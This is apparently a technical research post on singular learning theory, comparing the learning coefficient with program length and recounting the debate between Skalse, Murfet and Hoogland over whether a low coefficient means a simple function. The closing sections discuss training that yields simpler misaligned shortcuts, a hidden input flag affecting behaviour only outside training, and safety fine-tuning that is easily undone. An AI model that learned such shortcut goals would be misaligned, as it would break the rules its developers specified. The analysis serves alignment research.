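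If w\* is the true rule, we can remove the factor of two from the error bound by applying the tolerance to the Kullback–Leibler divergence on each input instead of the log-probabilities. We then average over the settings within this tolerance. Because minus the logarithm of an average is at most the average of minus the logarithms, this gives a bound of the same form. With ε = 1/N, the bound grows like λ log₂ N. So λ over all of X limits a Bayesian learner's total error on any sequence of inputs from X, as long as the learner keeps seeing the correct labels.

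The existing samplers can estimate this λ for a small X, using the network's own outputs as labels. For a language model, X would be far too large, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. A uniform sample would be almost entirely nonsense, and any one prompt of interest would be too rare to affect the estimate.

### Program length

Algorithmic information theory measures the complexity of a whole function by the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it, called its description length or Kolmogorov complexity. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant, because a program in one language can simulate another. The corresponding ideal learner is Solomonoff induction, which is Bayesian and uses programs as its hypotheses. In Bushnaq's restatement of its error bound for labelled inputs, the total excess error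 is at most the length of the shortest program for the true rule, whatever the inputs.

Short programs have an advantage for much the same reason low-λ regions do. With a uniform prior over programs of a fixed length, a rule that needs only the first 20 bits gets about 2⁻²⁰ of the weight, since the other bits can take any values. These unused bits resemble parameters that have no effect on a network's output.

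The two measures still rank functions differently. In the coin example, a program could return x₁, x₂, or 0.3718x₁ + 0.6282x₂. The last rule needs extra bits for its decimals, but at a tolerance of 0.1 all three have a C of 12.3 bits. The measures also differ in how strongly they favour one function over another as data accumulate. If two programs agree on all the training data and one is three bits shorter, the shorter one remains eight times as probable however much data arrive, whereas a difference in λ gives odds that grow like a power of n.

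Description length also does not determine the choice between coin and wall. The programs "return x₁" and "return x₂" have the same length, so a small change to the programming language can make either one shorter than the other.

Bushnaq asks whether learning with a network is nearly equivalent to learning with programs of limited memory and running time. One conjecture is that the program learner does as well as the network learner, apart from the bits needed to describe the architecture and a small loss of precision. The reverse conjecture is that the network learner does as well as the program learner. Bushnaq thinks something like the first conjecture is true, but that the reverse is false for some architectures, such as polynomials. The reverse might hold for recurrent networks, or for transformers that write out intermediate steps, though Bushnaq's attempts to prove it for those transformers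 ran into difficulties.

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, prove a result similar to the first conjecture, without limits on memory or running time. They construct a program that picks a parameter setting at random from the prior and then generates data from it. A program cannot pick a real number exactly, so theirs narrows the setting to smaller and smaller cells. By step t, the cell is small enough that the error in the log-probability is at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, so the program's probability for any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian learner's. Because Solomonoff induction includes this program among its hypotheses, its code length for the data (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives them) exceeds the Bayesian learner's by at most a constant.

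For independent samples from one distribution, the free energy formula then gives an upper bound on that code length, with λ as the coefficient of log n. The bound can be very loose. If the true rule has a short program, as the coin rule does, Solomonoff induction's excess code length stays below a constant, while the network learner's grows like λ log n. Troiani and Murfet do not show that a function with a low λ has a short program, and their λ applies only to the distribution that produced the data.

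### Does a low λ mean a simple function?

These distinctions matter for the common argument that training favours simple goals, so the learned goal is the simple one. Singular learning theory would support this argument only if gradient descent favours a low λ, as a Bayesian learner does, and if a low λ on the training inputs implies that the function is simple on all inputs. The first condition is still a conjecture.

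Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, denies that λ and simplicity are necessarily connected. Skalse argues that which functions a learner tends to learn depends on its prior and on its parameter-function map, the rule that assigns a function to each parameter setting. Singular learning theory abstracts away from both, so Skalse concludes that it cannot explain why neural networks generalise well from limited data.

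Skalse's example is a polynomial of degree four with 15 parameters. One of its five coefficients is a single parameter, and the others are products of two, three, four and five parameters. The only training point is (1,1), which both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit. According to Skalse, x⁴ has the lower λ because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged, so the learner is biased towards x⁴ even though it looks more complicated.

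On the single input x = 1, however, the calculation gives λ = ½ for every solution. Here K = ½(s − 1)², where s is the sum of the five coefficients. One coefficient is a single parameter, so s changes at a constant rate as that parameter varies, and K behaves like one square around every solution. The two functions lie on one smooth piece of the solution set, as the coin and wall settings do.

λ is also the same for both functions if the inputs fill an interval and each function serves as its own reference. K is then comparable to the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. Each coefficient contributes ½, whether it is a single parameter or a product and whether its correct value is 0 or 1, so λ is 5/2 for both functions. Only the multiplicity differs. It is 11 for the function whose own coefficient is a single parameter and 7 for the one whose coefficient is a product of five.

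A higher multiplicity means a larger volume of near-matches when ε is small. We can therefore bias the learner slightly towards either function, without changing λ, by choosing which power of x gets the single parameter. This supports Skalse's claim that the parameter-function map matters, even though λ doesn't favour x⁴.

The theory still depends on the map, though, because K contains f(x,w), so λ depends on the map's values on the support. In the discussion below the post, Skalse calls it a "type error" to say that a function has a low λ, because the same function can have a high λ in one architecture and a low λ in another. The same function can also have a different λ on different inputs, as the ReLU examples showed.

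### Murfet's reply

Daniel Murfet, a co-author of several of the papers above, replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine an almost-true parameter setting within a particular model, and was never meant to measure complexity independently of a model. Description length involves no such search, so the two measures may be related but need not agree.

Murfet also separated two questions that people often merge. The first is how a model with far more parameters than classical statistics would allow can generalise. He thinks the theory comes close to answering this, apart from issues such as the infinite-data limit and the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular do well on real data, which he thinks the theory is far from answering. Skalse agreed that this was exactly the criticism. Murfet accepted that some introductions to the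 theory had given readers the wrong impression, and said that its value for now lay in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure.

Both questions are about test data from the training distribution. When a commenter asked whether "generalisation" meant something more than low test error, Skalse said it mostly did not. Murfet's defence therefore doesn't depend on λ being informative about behaviour on inputs outside the support, but the argument about simple goals does.

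Jesse Hoogland gave a reason to expect low λ and simplicity to go together in neural networks. The output of a ReLU network with one input consists of straight pieces joined at corners. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the corner between them disappears and the join can move along the line without changing the output, so the simpler function has an extra free direction. Hoogland expects something similar for other building blocks of algorithms. Skalse replied that this is probably true of neural networks, but that other parameterisations can break the connection.

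Even in a ReLU network, a lower λ indicates a simpler function only over the inputs in the loss. λ is lower when a corner can move without changing the loss, either because it doesn't bend the function at all or because it lies beyond the training range. A corner beyond the range still bends the function there, so only the first case makes the whole function simpler.

Skalse's own explanation involves the whole function. Skalse argues that random parameters produce a function of complexity k with probability roughly 2^(−k), and that gradient descent resembles random sampling from the parameters that fit the data. In Bushnaq's notation, random parameters produce a function to within the tolerance with probability 2^(−C), so the first claim means that C is close to the function's description length.

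One half of this claim is easy to justify. A commenter on Skalse's post pointed out that any parameter-function map with a short description must give complex functions low probability, because we could describe any high-probability function briefly by naming the map and the region of parameters. This applies to polynomials as much as to neural networks, so the commenter argued that neural networks must differ by giving low probability to fewer of the simple functions. Bushnaq's second conjecture covers this direction and is still unproved. If it held with a small constant, a short program for a goal would guarantee that goal a substantial share of the prior, but this wouldn't decide between two goals with equally short programs.

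### Should complexity depend on the distribution?

Another objection to λ is that a measure of complexity should not depend on the true distribution. We want to predict whether a learner will generalise before we know the distribution, since learning would be unnecessary if we already knew it.

The VC dimension, a measure from classical learning theory, does not depend on the input distribution. It is the largest number of inputs to which a model can assign yes-or-no labels in every possible combination. Skalse cites a theorem that, for such classifiers, a learner that minimises its training error on enough samples comes close to the best error the model can achieve. The number of samples needed depends on the VC dimension and the desired accuracy, but not on the distribution.

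For large networks, this independence makes the guarantee weak. Skalse notes that a network that fits MNIST can often also fit a version with random labels on the test images. A measure that ignores the data is the same for the real and the random labels, so it cannot explain why the network does well on the real ones. λ can differ between the two cases, so its dependence on the data is an advantage for a theory of in-distribution generalisation.

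Removing the dependence would not help with new inputs either. Suppose a model contains only two classifiers, one that outputs "yes" if the agent reaches the coin and one that outputs "yes" if it reaches the wall. Its VC dimension is 1. If the agent reaches both or neither in every training episode, both classifiers have zero error, and the theorem's guarantee holds even for a learner that chooses the wall classifier. But that classifier is wrong on every episode where the agent reaches only one of the two. The theorem holds for any distribution, but it assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

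The objection does show that anyone reporting λ should say which inputs they used. If we use the network's own outputs as the reference, we can choose those inputs without knowing any correct labels.

### From data to structure to behaviour

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that making AI systems safe requires understanding how patterns in the training data shape the geometry of the loss, how that geometry guides training towards certain internal structures, and how those structures determine the way the system generalises. Two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their outputs in different ways, so testing alone cannot show that a system is safe.

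Some experimental evidence supports the first part of the chain. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely linked to the induction circuit in a 3-million-parameter language model. Giving some of these tokens more weight in training made the circuit form earlier, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented its formation.

λ is of limited use for the last part of the chain, from structure to generalisation, because that part depends on behaviour outside the support. Changing a structure that affects the output on the training inputs usually changes the loss, so such a structure can affect λ, while one that only new inputs activate does not. In the earlier model w₁x + w₂sx, where the flag s is always 0 in training, λ is ½ whatever w₂ is. Someone who inspected the network directly could read off w₂ and predict the output for s = 1. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues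 recommend research into internal structure as well as the geometry of the loss, and this example is one reason not to rely on the geometry alone.

They also warn that training can produce a simple but misaligned solution even when the training data fully specify the intended behaviour. Following thousands of pages of rules may take a complex function, while a shortcut that satisfies most of them may be much simpler. If the shortcut has a slightly higher loss and a lower λ, the Bayesian posterior favours it until there are enough data, as in the gridworld. They assume that more training steps have a similar effect to more data, and cite work by Carroll and colleagues on regression in support. They add that compressing a finished model to run on a phone or a robot tends to make it simpler but reduce its performance, which could make the problem worse.

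This warning doesn't depend on behaviour outside the support, because the shortcut breaks some rules on the training inputs. Its mistakes therefore increase the loss, and Bayesian learning trades that increase off against complexity, which λ measures. The theory can support the argument, provided that gradient descent behaves enough like Bayesian learning.

When both solutions fit the training data perfectly, however, there is no critical sample size. If the misaligned solution has the lower λ, collecting more data of the same kind only increases its advantage.

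If the intended solution has the lower λ, more data favour it instead. To know which case applies, we would have to identify the two solutions by their behaviour on inputs that separate them, then compare their learning coefficients on the training inputs. Comparing their complexity over a wider set of inputs can give the wrong answer, because in the model with x₃, training favoured the function that was more complex over the wider set.

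Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that we know little about which structures survive a change in the data. They worry that the structures responsible for a system's alignment may be more fragile than those responsible for its skills, and cite studies in which safety fine-tuning was easy to undo. Comparing the fragility of the two kinds of structure would require measurements on the changed data.
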